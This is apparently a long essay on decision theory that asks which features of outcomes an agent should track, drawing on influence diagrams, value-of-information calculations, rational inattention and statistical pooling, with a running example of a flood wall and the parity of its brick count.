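Dreier (1996), whose argument Mamou summarises, would ask Maurice whether he cares which alternative he turns down when he stays at home. If Maurice never noticed the cycle, or noticed it and didn't care, his preferences are irrational. The test is an imaginary choice between mountaineering and staying at home *having refused Rome*. Nobody could really offer him this choice, because if he were offered mountaineering and stayed at home, he would be refusing mountaineering. But if he says he would rather stay at home in the imaginary case, he ranks one way of staying at home above mountaineering and the other below it, so the distinction between them reflects something he cares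 about.

The new owner passes this kind of test. Asked to choose between two walls that differ only in whether the number of bricks is even, she picks the even one. The man who chose the hedge says his two brick walls are the same to him, so they count as one outcome and his choices are cyclical.

Mamou objects that Dreier's test can give the wrong answer. He invents Mauricette, who makes the same three choices as Maurice for different reasons. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to home, and she loves Rome even more. But if she goes to Rome knowing she could have stayed at home, she gets homesick. She fails the test because nothing about refusing Rome makes her like home more than the mountains. Yet her choices make sense if we split "Rome" instead of "home", counting Rome as a different outcome when she could have stayed at home.

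Dreier could reply that he would ask about every option and every alternative, and then Mauricette would pass. Mamou thinks this is too demanding. With three options and pairwise choices, there are six finely described outcomes and fifteen pairs of them, but only three of those pairs are choices that anyone could face. This is a problem for outcomes that differ in what the person refused, but much less of a problem for outcomes that differ in whether a wall has an even or odd number of bricks. Both kinds of wall exist, so someone can offer the new owner one of each and see which she takes.

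Philip Pettit (1991), again in Mamou's account, distinguished outcomes by the properties that people desire. In Mamou's example, John wants to go to the cinema tonight, but this will disappoint his mother, who had hoped to spend the evening with him. His going has two properties, and he likes only one of them. Pettit argued that decision theory starts from attitudes to outcomes and can't determine by itself when two outcomes are the same. The answer has to come from the everyday practice of explaining what people do by what they want. On this view, the new owner's outcomes differ in parity because she desires evenness.

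Mamou finds this unconvincing because Pettit doesn't explicitly support the claim that decision theory must rely on everyday psychology. Pettit's defenders might reply that we have little else to go on. We use everyday explanations to tell Maurice, who dreads looking like a coward, from a man who picks hedges at random. But these explanations are a weak safeguard, since an inventive observer can credit someone with a desire for almost any property.

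Mamou separates the description of a problem from its solution. Maurice can describe his holidays as three outcomes or as four, but he has to say which one description includes everything he cares about. His preferences are irrational if the list of three is complete, but not if the list of four is. Somebody has to choose a description before decision theory can be used to check it for consistency. Mamou thinks this separation defends the moderate Humean against Broome's argument, but he admits that choosing the description calls for another theory, which he doesn't supply.

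### Which properties move people to choose

In *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, Dietrich and List (2013) proposed that people's preferences come from the reasons that motivate them and how they weigh combinations of those reasons. Their 2016 paper applies the idea to choices. Every option has countless properties, but a person in a given situation considers only some of them, which Dietrich and List call *motivationally salient*. Someone buying yoghurt may consider whether it is low-fat and whether it tastes of fruit. Their example of a property that shoppers ignore is whether the label has an odd or even number of letters.

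The model consists of a list of the properties that are salient in each situation and a ranking of bundles of properties. The person takes the option whose bundle of salient properties ranks highest.

Some salient properties depend on what else is on offer. "Polite Pauline", a character in their paper, avoids taking the last fruit of its kind and otherwise wants the biggest one. From a basket with two small apples and a big banana, she takes an apple, because she ranks *small and polite* above *big*. If someone removes one of the apples, each remaining fruit is the last of its kind, and she takes the banana. Her ranking of these bundles of properties stays the same throughout, though anyone who looked only at the fruit would conclude that she had changed her mind. The model can treat Maurice similarly, with "looks cowardly" as a property of staying at home when the alternative is mountaineering.

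Dietrich and List accept that their model is empty if the analyst may use any property, because properties as specific as "this is home, from a choice of home or Rome" let it fit every possible pattern of choices. So the analyst must first list the properties that could plausibly matter, and a person's choices can then refute the model's claims. They answer the complaint that such a list is arbitrary by arguing that practically all scientific theories rest on auxiliary assumptions, and that listing the options in ordinary choice theory is also such an assumption. If several explanations still fit, Dietrich and List favour properties that make an observable difference to choices, explanations that agree with what people report, and explanations that use fewer properties.

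The new owner's "even" belongs on the list because she says it matters to her and it observably affects what she does. She adds her spare brick only when the count is odd. Dietrich and List exclude the letters on yoghurt labels because they find it implausible that these affect anyone's choice. That is a claim about psychology, so it allows for an unusual shopper who does count them.

Their approach also lets us test the bad explanation of why the man chose the hedge. If parity explained his choices, he would prefer the bank to an odd brick wall. We can offer him those two, and if he takes the wall, the explanation fails. Splitting outcomes by the options on offer makes such a test impossible, because each outcome then occurs in only one choice and implies nothing about the next one.

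Schwarz, in *Dietrich and List on reasons*, objects that Dietrich and List give no informative account of what makes a property salient. Suppose you prefer coffee to peppermint tea for the taste, and the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones. A model in which you care only about the colour of the cup predicts your choice just as well. Dietrich and List could reply that we can ask you what you care about, or serve the tea in red cups and see what you do. These tests would help us find the salient property, but they don't define salience. Schwarz suggests that Dietrich and List might define a salient property as one that is a reason for the person's preference, but then they couldn't explain reasons in terms of salience. Someone deciding which properties to include in her outcomes probably doesn't need a definition of salience, since she only needs to know which properties she cares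 about.

Another of Schwarz's points matters more to her. If it is raining, the rain is a good reason to carry an umbrella. But the outcome with the umbrella is better than the one without it because you stay warm and dry, not because of the rain, which falls in both. The rain explains why the umbrella has that effect.

To the wall's first owner, height matters as the rain does, only because it affects whether the field stays dry. The owner would give height as the reason for laying another course, and may think of little else before a flood, but the descriptions of outcomes need to include only whether the field is dry.

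## Tracing how a feature bears on what is valued

To find out which features besides height are worth tracking, the wall's first owner has to work out how each one connects to the field. Decision analysts draw these connections in an *influence diagram*, a graph whose arrows join choices, chance events and utilities.

### Drawing the wall

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses diagrams whose arrows run from causes to effects. A decision node stands for the agent's choice, utility nodes for what the agent wants to maximise, and other nodes for the remaining features of the world. An arrow from a feature to the decision node means that the agent knows that feature when choosing.

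Working backwards is easiest, starting from the field, which is a utility node worth 1 if it stays dry and 0 if it floods. Whether it floods depends on how many courses the wall has at the time, which depends on how many it has now and on whether the owner lays another. Laying a course uses bricks and a day's work, so cost is a second utility node, and the owner maximises the sum of the two.

$$\text{courses now} \to \text{courses at the flood} \leftarrow \text{lay a course?}$$

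$$\text{courses at the flood} \to \text{field} \qquad\qquad \text{lay a course?} \to \text{cost}$$

The number of bricks in the wall depends on how many courses the builders laid and on how many half-bricks they used to fill gaps:

$$\text{courses now} \to \text{brick count} \leftarrow \text{half-bricks}$$

A path of arrows leads from the present number of courses to the field, so changing that number could change whether the field floods. No arrow leads out of the brick count, so changing the count alone can't affect the field. But the owner may still learn something about the field from the count, because both depend on the number of courses.

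### Causes, signs and screening off

The book chapter *Decision Making via Graphical Models* uses grey hair to illustrate the difference between causes and signs. People with grey hair are more likely to be over fifty, but dyeing your hair grey won't make you older. In a causal diagram, changing a feature from outside removes the arrows that lead into it and keeps the arrows that lead out. Dyeing your hair therefore removes the arrow from age to hair colour and leaves age unchanged.

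Someone who only wants to make a good guess can use causes as well as effects. The chapter's example is guessing which of two American cities is larger. Being a state capital brings jobs and makes a city grow, while having a professional football team is an effect of a city's size. Both facts are useful clues, but the length of the city's name isn't one, because it is neither a cause nor an effect of size.

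The brick count is a clue of the football-team kind. Suppose that eleven courses took the builders between 440 and 475 bricks, and twelve took between 465 and 510. A total of 490 then proves that the wall is high, and a total of 470 leaves the owner unsure. But an owner who has already counted the courses learns nothing more about the flood from either total:

$$P(\text{flood} \mid \text{courses}, \text{brick count}) = P(\text{flood} \mid \text{courses})$$

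When this holds, the number of courses *screens off* the brick count from the flood. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a program that recommends how much someone should eat. The program can't observe how active the person is, but it has a step count from a fitness tracker. The tracker also estimates the distance walked, but it calculates this from the steps alone, so a program that has the step count can ignore the distance.

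We can often see screening off in a diagram without knowing any probabilities. Observing the middle of a chain blocks it, so once we know how many courses the wall has at the flood, we learn nothing more about the field from the number it had earlier. Observing a common cause also blocks the connection between its effects, as happened with the brick count. Observing a common effect, however, can make one of its causes informative about another. We can't infer anything about the wall's height from the number of half-bricks alone. But if the owner knows that the total is 470, learning that the builders used many half-bricks makes a low wall more likely, because half-bricks would explain the large total.

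If the agent's observations block every path between two features, the features are *d-separated*. Learning about one then gives the agent no further information about the other, whatever the probabilities are.

### Good news and a loose brick

Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* defines the desirability of a proposition as the average utility of the possible worlds where it is true, weighted by each world's probability given the proposition. This formula, which gave the value of "a high wall" as an average over finer outcomes, also measures how welcome it would be to learn that the proposition is true.

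Suppose for the moment that the owner can only wait for the flood. In the original example, all four combinations of height and parity were equally likely. The news that it is high has desirability 1, and the news that it is low has desirability 0. The news that the brick total is odd has desirability

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

and so does the news that it is even. The owner's prospects were worth ½ before hearing anything, so neither piece of news is good or bad.

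If the builders instead laid exactly seven bricks in every course, eleven courses would make 77 bricks and twelve would make 84, so the parity of the total would reveal the height, as it did with courses of 41 bricks. "The total is even" would then have desirability 1 and "the total is odd" desirability 0. The owner still wouldn't value evenness for itself, but would welcome the news that the total is even as much as the news that the wall is high.

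The parity of the total is worth observing but not worth controlling. If the owner mortars a loose brick on top of a wall of 77 bricks, the total becomes 78, but the wall still has eleven courses and the field still floods. An even total has a desirability of 1 when the builders left it that way. But "The owner added a brick and the total is now even" is true only if the total was odd before, so its desirability is 0. If the owner adds a brick without counting, the desirability of the owner's prospects is still ½.

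Jeffrey's formula can favour an action merely because it is a sign of something good. The usual example is Newcomb's problem, which the chapter on graphical models also discusses. You can take a covered box alone, or take it together with a transparent box containing $1,000. A very accurate predictor has put $1,000,000 in the covered box if she expected you to take it alone, and nothing if she expected you to take both. Taking only the covered box is better news, because it suggests that the million is there. But she has already filled the box or left it empty, and either way taking both gets you $1,000 more. Philosophers disagree about which choice is right. Everitt and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that causal influence diagrams favour taking both boxes, since in these diagrams a decision can affect only what comes after it. The dispute matters for the owner only if the decision to add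 a brick is itself a sign of how high the wall is.

### What is worth observing and what is worth controlling

The diagram for the seven-brick wall needs a few more parts. The owner can now leave the wall alone, lay a full course or add a loose brick. The number of courses now determines the parity now, and that parity and the owner's decision together determine the parity at the flood:

$$\text{courses now} \to \text{parity now} \to \text{parity at the flood} \leftarrow \text{decision}$$

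Everitt and colleagues give criteria for reading three properties from such a diagram:

- A feature has *value of information* if the agent could expect more utility by learning it before choosing. The diagram allows this if the feature is not d-separated from every utility that the decision can affect, given the decision and whatever else the agent observes. The criterion covers only features that the decision doesn't affect, because an agent can't observe the result of a choice before making it.
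- A feature has *value of control* if the agent would gain from the power to decide how it depends on its causes. To test for this, delete the arrows into the decision from observations that the agent can safely ignore, then look for a path along the arrows from the feature to a utility.
- An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a feature if its decision can make a difference to its utility by way of that feature. The diagram allows this if a path along the arrows runs from the decision, through the feature, to a utility.

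Value of control assumes a power the agent may not have. In the 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues quote a description of it as what someone would pay "a hypothetical wizard" to control the feature. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, objected that this exaggerates the incentives that shape what an agent does. A chess program would always gain from making its opponent resign at once, even if none of its moves could cause this. The instrumental control incentive avoids the problem by requiring the path to start at the agent's decision.

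If the owner hasn't observed anything yet, the criteria give these results:

| Feature | Can it be worth observing? | Can it be worth controlling? | Can the owner's decision use it as a means? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courses now | Yes | Yes | No |
| Courses at the flood | Outside the criterion | Yes | Yes |
| Parity now | Yes | No | No |
| Parity now, if the owner has counted the courses | No | No | No |
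| Parity at the flood | Outside the criterion | No | No |

The owner would be glad if someone had added a twelfth course to the wall last year, so the present number of courses has value of control, but the owner can't change that number now. Laying a course today changes the number at the flood, which is why the owner does it. It also raises the total from 77 bricks to 84, making it even, but the change in parity is a side effect because no arrow leads from the parity at the flood to anything the owner values.

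In a similar example from the 2019 paper, physical activity improves fitness and also dirties gym clothes. The dirty clothes are worth observing because they may reveal exercise that the step counter missed, but dirtying them in some other way won't make anyone fitter.

If the owner checks the parity before choosing, the diagram gains an arrow from parity to the decision. A path then runs from parity through the decision to the field, so the diagram now allows parity to have value of control. Forcing the total to be even would still be useless, and parity would no longer indicate height, but the owner could gain from a more reliable sign. On the original wall, for example, a wizard could help the owner by making all low walls odd and all high walls even. This wouldn't help on the seven-brick wall, where parity is already a perfect sign of height. Likewise, forcing the step count to a particular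 number doesn't help the program that recommends food, but better tracker firmware might, because it would make the count more accurate.

The new owner likes an even number of bricks for its own sake, so we add an arrow from the parity at the flood to her utility. She now has a reason to control parity, and she can use it when deciding whether to add a loose brick. She also has a reason to check the present parity, even if she has counted the courses and has no doubts about the flood. We take her preference as given when we draw the diagram, whereas the experiment with the mouse and the cheese was an attempt to discover such preferences from behaviour.

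Everitt and colleagues developed the criteria to analyse machine learning systems. One of their invented examples is a program that predicts applicants' university grades and is given their gender and high school. Race affects which school students attend, the school affects their education, and gender affects none of these. Knowing gender therefore does not improve the program's predictions. Knowing race would not improve them either once the program has the school, because race affects the grade only through the school. Yet the predictions still depend on race, since an applicant of another race might have gone to a different school. Similarly, an owner who checks only the parity of the seven-brick wall is responding to its height without counting the courses. So a list of what an agent observes can leave out features that its choices depend on.

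### What the diagram can't settle

Everitt and colleagues prove that their criteria are *sound* and *complete* for problems with a single decision. Soundness means that if a criterion rules out value of information for a feature, for example, the feature has none, whatever probabilities and utilities we put into the diagram. Completeness means that if the criterion doesn't rule it out, at least one choice of probabilities and utilities makes the feature worth observing, so no other test that uses only the diagram could rule out more cases. With other probabilities and utilities, the feature may still not be worth observing.

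In the original wall, the number of courses also affected the brick count, which determined whether the total was odd or even. The diagram therefore has a path from courses to parity, which means parity could be worth observing. But observing it is worthless, because an odd total is equally likely in a low wall and a high one. The diagram can't show this because it leaves out the probabilities.

Such an exact balance is rare. In 2019 Everitt and colleagues cited a result by Meek to answer the worry that diagrams overestimate incentives, and suggested that it could be adapted to show that almost all probability distributions produce an incentive wherever the diagram allows one. That seems too strong when an agent chooses between a few fixed options. Suppose low and high walls are equally likely, and 52% of low walls and 48% of high walls have an odd total. The chance of a low wall is then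 0.52 if the total is odd and 0.48 if it is even. If a course costs 0.2 and saves a field worth 1 whenever the wall is low, the owner should lay it in either case. Parity gives information about height but doesn't help the owner decide, and this would still be true if we changed all of these numbers slightly. The 2021 paper recognises that learning a feature may not raise the utility that the agent can get, even if the feature gives information about utility, so the proof of completeness needed a separate argument.

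The diagram also omits the size of effects. It looks the same whether a missing course lets in a puddle or enough water to drown the whole crop, so it can't show which of two useful features matters more. The owner has to know the causal relations before drawing it, and a single fixed diagram is poorly suited to relations that change. For example, if a flood washed out the foundations, the number of courses would be irrelevant from then on.

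### How finely to define the feature

So far "height" has meant the number of courses, but the owner could also measure the wall in millimetres, or note only whether it is taller than a person. The philosophers Stephen Yablo and James Woodward proposed that causes and effects should be *proportional*, meaning that we should describe them at matching levels of detail. Shin and Gerstenberg explain this with a light switch in *Learning what matters*. If the bulb is only on or off, "up" and "down" are enough to describe the switch. A dimmer needs a continuous scale because the brightness of its bulb varies continuously.

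The owner's field either floods or stays dry, so "at least twelve courses" is detailed enough. "At least ten courses" would be too coarse, because it covers walls that fail as well as walls that hold. If every missing course let the water reach another strip of crops, the owner would need the actual number of courses. The owner can't use proportionality to choose which features to describe. Shin and Gerstenberg say that this choice requires considering the agent's goals.

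Shin and Gerstenberg ran two experiments to find out whether people simplify in this way. In the first, 482 people predicted whether objects would switch on a machine. The objects were a dark cube, a light cube, a dark cylinder and a light cylinder, and for most participants only shape or only colour made a difference. After 16 predictions, a surprise question asked which object they had just seen. Shin and Gerstenberg expected people who got this wrong to remember the relevant feature more often than the irrelevant one. The errors leaned that way in both groups, significantly among people who hadn't seen the result of the last trial (*p* = 0.01) but not among those who had (*p* = 0.06). People who had made only two predictions favoured neither feature and were more likely to remember the whole object.

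People might also have made these errors because they remembered whether they had answered "on" or "off" and picked an object to match. The second experiment ruled out this explanation by asking a new question in the surprise test. First, 359 people predicted whether a block sliding down a ramp would cross a finish line. The block stopped at one of four positions, with the line between the second and third. The colours of the block and the ramp showed how much friction each had. Both affected where the block stopped, but only one determined whether it crossed. The surprise test then asked exactly where the block would stop. When the answer was one of the two positions beside the line, people who were wrong still chose a position on the correct side an estimated 90% of the time.

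Two of the predictions failed. Shin and Gerstenberg expected no such pattern after only four trials, but the figure was already 73%. For another group, they moved the line to between the third and fourth positions, and expected people who misjudged a block that stopped third to choose second more often than fourth. These people chose second an estimated 59% of the time, which was too uncertain to rule out an even split. Blocks that stopped second gave clearer evidence. People tended to mistake this position for the first when the line was in its old place, and for the third when the line had moved. Both groups had watched essentially the same videos, so the difference in their errors came from what they were trying to predict.

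Besides proportionality, Woodward recommends choosing variables that have unambiguous effects when someone changes them, and causal relations that stay stable when background conditions change. Changing the brick count has ambiguous effects, since seven more bricks might make a new course or a heap at one end. The link between parity and height is unstable, because a single loose brick breaks it.

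Woodward's criteria are meant for finding causes. In *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice*, Rice (2024) argues that scientists usually face an earlier limit, the "tyranny of availability", because they have to build models from the measurements and methods they have. In one of his examples, ecologists modelling a disease in mule deer divided the land into blocks of 30 by 30 kilometres because the existing data on deer movement were at that scale. Their method also cut the time needed to simulate a year from 45 hours to 3.85 seconds. Similarly, biologists who want to measure an animal's fitness often record how much it eats or how many eggs it fertilises instead.

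Rice concludes that we should call a variable the best only among those that someone could use in a working model. He gives availability priority over other reasons because it narrows the choice before they apply, but he allows exceptions, such as when scientists do better to develop a new kind of model. An owner can also sometimes remove this limit by buying a better instrument.

Suppose ivy has covered the seven-brick wall and nobody can count the courses, but an old ledger records that the builders used an odd number of bricks. Woodward's criteria would favour the number of courses over parity, but the owner can learn only the parity. If nobody has altered the wall since, the owner can conclude from the ledger that it needs another course.

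## Working out whether a feature is worth the cost of tracking

An influence diagram can show that learning a feature might help, but the owner needs probabilities and costs to work out whether it would help enough to justify the effort. Suppose the wall is low with probability 0.4 and, independently, a flood comes with probability 0.5. The water gets over a low wall but never a high one. A flooded field costs the owner 100, and reinforcing the wall costs 15 and always works.

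### What it is worth to know the height

If the owner does nothing, the field floods with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the expected loss is 20. Reinforcing loses 15 for certain. An owner who knows nothing more should therefore reinforce.

Now let the owner learn the height before choosing. If the wall is low, doing nothing has an expected loss of 50, so the owner reinforces and loses 15. If the wall is high, the owner leaves it alone and loses nothing. Before the answer comes, the expected loss is

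$$0.4 \times 15 + 0.6 \times 0 = 6$$

which is 9 less than the 15 the owner would otherwise lose. Knowing the height is worth 9.

The engineer Ronald Howard worked out this measure in a 1966 paper that appears in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984). He imagined a clairvoyant who offers to reveal an uncertain quantity before the decision, and asked how much the offer is worth. For a feature *X* with possible values *x*, the answer is

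$$\text{value of knowing } X = \sum_x P(x)\,\max_a EU(a \mid x) \;-\; \max_a EU(a)$$

The sum is the expected utility of an agent that learns the feature's value and then picks its best action. The term after the minus sign is the expected utility of an agent that must pick the same action whatever the value is.

Howard objected to engineers who measured information by probabilities alone, as Claude Shannon had done for communications. By Shannon's measure, he wrote, losing all your assets in the stock market is exactly as informative as having whale steak for supper, if the two are equally likely. By the same measure, the wall's height and its parity in the original example are equally informative, because learning either one removes the same amount of uncertainty.

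Information is useful to the owner only when it changes what the owner does, and the figure of 9 averages over a case where it does and a case where it doesn't. With probability 0.6, the owner hears that the wall is high and saves 15. With probability 0.4, the owner hears that it is low, reinforces it as already planned, and gains nothing.

### Signs that are only partly reliable

Howard used the value of the clairvoyant's information as an upper bound on the value of any real information. No real survey of the wall can be worth more than 9, so the owner can turn down a surveyor who charges 12 without asking how good the survey is.

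Checking whether the brick total is odd or even is one such survey. If this is unrelated to height, the chance of a low wall is still 0.4 either way. The owner reinforces in both cases, so the survey is worth 0.

Where the builders laid regular courses, parity can be a sign of height. Suppose odd totals usually go with low walls and even totals with high ones, and that the reading matches the height 80% of the time. An odd total then has probability 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44, and it raises the chance of a low wall to 0.32 / 0.44, or about 0.73, so the owner reinforces. An even total has probability 0.56 and lowers the chance to 0.08 / 0.56, or about 0.14. Doing nothing then has an expected loss of about 7.14, which is less than 15, so the owner leaves the wall alone. The expected loss is now

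$$0.44 \times 15 + 0.56 \times 7.14 = 10.6$$

and the reading is worth 15 − 10.6 = 4.4.

A sign can be too weak to change the decision, as an earlier example showed. The owner should reinforce whenever the chance of a low wall is above 0.3, since 0.3 × 50 = 15. If parity matches height only 60% of the time, an even total lowers the chance only to about 0.31, so the owner would still reinforce and the reading is worth 0. With these costs, the reading has value only if it is right more than about 61% of the time.

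### Why the values do not add up

Height is worth 9 and the 80% parity reading is worth 4.4, but together they are worth only 9, because an owner who knows the height has no use for the parity reading.

Two features can also overlap in value when neither is a sign of the other. Suppose the owner could get a perfect flood forecast. With the forecast alone, the owner reinforces only if a flood is coming and loses 7.5 on average, so the forecast is worth 7.5. With both the forecast and the wall's height, the owner reinforces only if a flood is coming and the wall is low. The average loss is then 0.4 × 0.5 × 15 = 3, so the pair is worth 12, less than 16.5, the sum of their separate values.

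Features can also be worth more together than apart. In Howard's example, a company bids for a contract. Its cost is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the lowest rival bid is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2. Without more information, its best bid is 5/4, which gives an expected profit of 27/96. Knowing its own cost would add 1/96 and knowing the rival bid would add 27/96, but knowing both would add 29/96. The rival bid is only twice as variable as the cost, yet it is 27 times as valuable to know, because knowing it lets the company decide whether to win the contract.

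Costs complicate this further. Let the owner pay 4 to measure the height and 4 for the forecast. Height alone leaves a gain of 5 and the forecast alone a gain of 3.5, but buying both at the start leaves 4, so the owner would do better to measure the height and skip the forecast. Better still is to measure the height and buy the forecast only if the wall is low. The expected loss is then

$$4 + 0.4 \times (4 + 7.5) = 8.6$$

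which is a gain of 6.4. The owner who decides on a fixed list of features to track would miss this plan.

One measurement can also inform many decisions. If the reinforcement is sandbags that rot after one season, the owner faces the same choice every year, and knowing the height is worth 9 each time. A proper survey that costs 20 is then worth buying if the wall will keep its height for three years, but not if it is likely to settle after the next flood.

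### When the owner likes an even number

The new owner values an even count at 5 for its own sake. Odd and even are equally likely, and adding her spare brick costs 1. (Leave the field aside for now.) If she does nothing without counting, her expected utility is 2.5, and if she adds the brick blindly it is 1.5. If she knows the count, she gets 5 when it is even, and when it is odd she adds the brick and gets 4. This averages 4.5, so knowing the parity is worth

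$$4.5 - 2.5 = 2$$

If she can't add a brick, her expected utility is 2.5 with or without knowing the count, so she gains nothing by knowing it. An even count is worth 5 to her whether or not she can add a brick.

The value of counting also depends on how uncertain she is. If she is already 90% sure that the total is odd, she should add the brick without counting, for an expected utility of 3.5. Counting would raise this to 4.1, a gain of only 0.6.

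### The cost of ignoring a feature

So far the owner has only chosen whether to act. Often the choice is how much to do, such as how high to pile the sandbags, and then a rough formula can replace the full calculation.

Let *a* be the action and *x* the amount by which a feature differs from its average. An owner who ignores the feature does what would be best if *x* were 0. The truly best action differs from this by about *a*ₓ*x*, where *a*ₓ is how far one unit of the feature moves the best action. Utility is flat at its peak, so a small error in the action costs nothing to a first approximation. What is left is the next term of the Taylor series, which is half the curvature of utility times the square of the error:

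$$\text{loss} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,|u_{aa}|\,(a_x x)^2$$

The curvature |*u*ₐₐ| measures how fast utility falls away as the action moves from its best value. Averaging over *x*, whose variance is σ², gives

$$\text{expected loss} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,|u_{aa}|\,a_x^2\,\sigma^2$$

The loss from ignoring a feature does not depend on the feature's direct effect on utility. The parity of the protected monument affects the new owner's utility but not her best action, so *a*ₓ is 0 and she loses nothing by ignoring it.

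For the sandbags, take a curvature of 0.02, so that being 10 centimetres off costs ½ × 0.02 × 10² = 1. Three features then compare as follows:

| Feature | Standard deviation | Effect on the best height of the bags | Typical shift | Expected loss if ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak level of the river | 20 cm | 1 cm per cm | 20 cm | 4 |
| Height of the wall | 10 cm | 1 cm per cm | 10 cm | 1 |
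| Wind speed | 15 km/h | 0.2 cm per km/h | 3 cm | 0.09 |

If tracking costs 0.5 per feature, the owner should track the river and the wall and ignore the wind. The loss from ignoring a feature grows with the square of the shift, so it is four times as large for the river as for the wall, although the river varies only twice as much.

These losses can be added only if the features vary independently. If wind and high water tend to come together, with a correlation of 0.5, the errors from ignoring them push in the same direction, so the loss from ignoring both is 4.69 rather than 4.09.

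### Paying part of one's attention

The economist Gabaix, in *A Sparsity-Based Model of Bounded Rationality*, used this approximation to model how people simplify decisions. A consumer could in principle consider GDP growth, interest rates in Hungary and the state of the Amazonian forest, but in practice considers a handful of things. His agent gives each feature an amount of attention *m* between 0 and 1, and then acts as if the feature's deviation were *mx*. With *m* = 0 it assumes the usual value, and with *m* = 1 it sees the true one. It chooses *m* to minimise

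$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-m)^2\,\Lambda + \kappa\, m^{\alpha}, \qquad \Lambda = |u_{aa}|\,a_x^2\,\sigma^2$$

where κ is the price of attention and α sets how the cost grows. If attention has a fixed cost (α = 0), the agent either ignores a feature or attends to it fully, and it attends when Λ is at least 2κ. If the cost is quadratic (α = 2), it gives every relevant feature a little attention. With a linear cost (α = 1), which Gabaix recommends, the solution is

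$$m = \max\!\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\kappa}{\Lambda}\right)$$

so the agent drops minor features completely and its attention to the rest rises smoothly with their importance. With κ = 0.5, the sandbagging owner would give the river 0.94, the wall 0.75 and the wind 0. If the wall turned out to be 8 centimetres lower than usual, the owner would raise the bags by only 6.

People seem to attend only partly to some things. Gabaix cites one estimate that people respond to taxes with a weight of 0.35, and another that car buyers give fuel prices a weight of 0.72, though a third study of car buyers could not rule out full attention. These estimates support partial attention in general but don't test the formula, and Gabaix grants that no experiment has yet measured the exact shape of the attention function.

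*Rational inattention*, an approach that goes back to the economist Christopher Sims, treats limited attention as noise. The agent receives a noisy signal of each feature, and a more precise signal takes more attention. Knowing the signal is noisy, the agent moves its estimate only part of the way from its prior towards what it sees, so on average it also responds only partly to the truth. Gabaix regards his agent as partly an idealised, noise-free version of this one, and defends it mainly because it makes calculations far easier.

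The two models do imply different losses from inattention. If both agents respond with an average weight of one half, Gabaix's agent loses ½ × (½)² × Λ, or Λ/8. The agent with the noisy signal has an expected loss of Λ/4, because its actions fall short on average and also scatter around that average. An owner who misreads the river gauge at random therefore does worse on average than one who reads it correctly and always makes half the adjustment.

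It may seem that neither agent saves any effort, because to decide which of ten thousand features to ignore, it must first work out how much each one varies and how much each would change the best action. Gabaix suggests that fast, unconscious thought sorts the features and passes a few on for deliberate attention, but this is more a description of the problem than a solution.

Thomas Rice's engineering thesis, *The Economics of Decision Making* (1974), gives a more practical answer. It treats planning an analysis as a separate decision problem, in which more analysis is worth doing only if it improves the main decision by more than it costs. To value a piece of evidence, we would ordinarily have to consider every probability distribution we might hold after seeing it. Rice showed that if the payoff is a quadratic function of the decision and the uncertain quantity, we need to estimate only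 how far the evidence is likely to move our average estimate of that quantity. For other payoffs the result is approximate. The owner can apply this to the wind by asking whether any plausible forecast would change the height of the sandbags by more than a few centimetres.

The approximation suits choices of degree, but it can be badly wrong for all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to reinforce the wall. In that case, a parity reading that is right 60% of the time changes the owner's estimate of the danger but is worth exactly 0, because it doesn't change the decision.

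### How irrelevant features thin out the data

In the calculations so far, a free observation can never lower expected utility, because the owner can still do whatever seemed best before it. This holds for an agent that knows the probabilities. Most agents have to estimate them from past cases, so tracking an irrelevant feature can harm them even if observing it is free.

Grove and Koller (1991), in *Probability Estimation in face of Irrelevant Information*, describe a robot that delivers packages and must choose between driving, walking and using the post before it knows about the traffic or the rain. It has records of earlier trips, and it knows the day, the season, the forecast, the weight of the package, when the car was last serviced and the price of a stamp. Hardly any past trips match today on every feature, and none do if the date is included, so the robot can't reliably estimate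 the chance of heavy traffic from exact matches alone.

Suppose the wall's owner has records of 1,024 similar walls, with ten yes-or-no facts about each, including whether it was low and whether its brick total was odd. Ten such facts divide the records into 2¹⁰ = 1,024 groups, with one wall per group on average. From a single wall, the owner can only estimate that the chance of flooding is 0 or 1. If height is the only fact that matters, the owner can drop the other nine and have about 512 walls in each of two groups. When the true chance is 0.4, an estimate from 512 walls is typically off by about 0.02.

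To find out which features to drop, Grove and Koller use a statistical test. They split the matching records by one feature and compare the proportion in each group with the proportion overall. If the differences are small enough to be chance, they pool the groups, and then they repeat this with the next feature. Suppose the owner has records of 100 low walls, 50 with odd totals and 50 with even ones, and water got past 22 of the odd walls and 18 of the even. The proportions are 0.44 and 0.36, against 0.40 overall, and the test statistic is

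$$X^2 = \frac{50 \times 0.04^2 + 50 \times 0.04^2}{0.4 \times 0.6} \approx 0.67$$

At the conventional 5% level, the owner would keep the groups separate only if this were above 3.84. So the owner pools them and estimates 0.40. Pooling reduces the typical error from about 0.07 to 0.05.

Grove and Koller prove that, with enough data, using the same records to choose the groups and to make the estimate does not bias the result. If the feature is irrelevant, their estimate becomes as precise as the best unbiased estimate by somebody who knew that from the start. In simulations where the probabilities differed by up to 0.3, the procedure settled on keeping the groups separate after about 15 records in each. When the differences were at most 0.1, it took about 150, but pooling the groups also causes less error when the probabilities are close.

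The test needs a reasonable number of records in each group. A common rule of thumb, which Grove and Koller mention, is that each group should have more than five expected cases of the event. If the probability is 0.4 and there are 1,024 equally common cells, the owner needs records of over 12,800 walls. An owner with fewer has to use knowledge of how walls and floods work to rule out some features beforehand. The method allows for this by skipping the test for any feature that somebody already knows to be irrelevant.

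### Truths that serve no purpose

By these calculations, nobody has a reason to count the bricks in the protected monument, since no choice depends on the count. A critic may say this leaves out the obvious point that knowing something can be good even if it isn't useful.

Some philosophers think that pointless beliefs are bad for us. Gilbert Harman used the rule that "one should not clutter one's mind with trivialities" to argue against the view that we ought to believe everything that follows from what we already believe. An owner who believes that the wall is high could infer that it is high or the moon is cheese, that it is high or the moon is glass, and so on for ever, but doing so would waste limited mental capacity.

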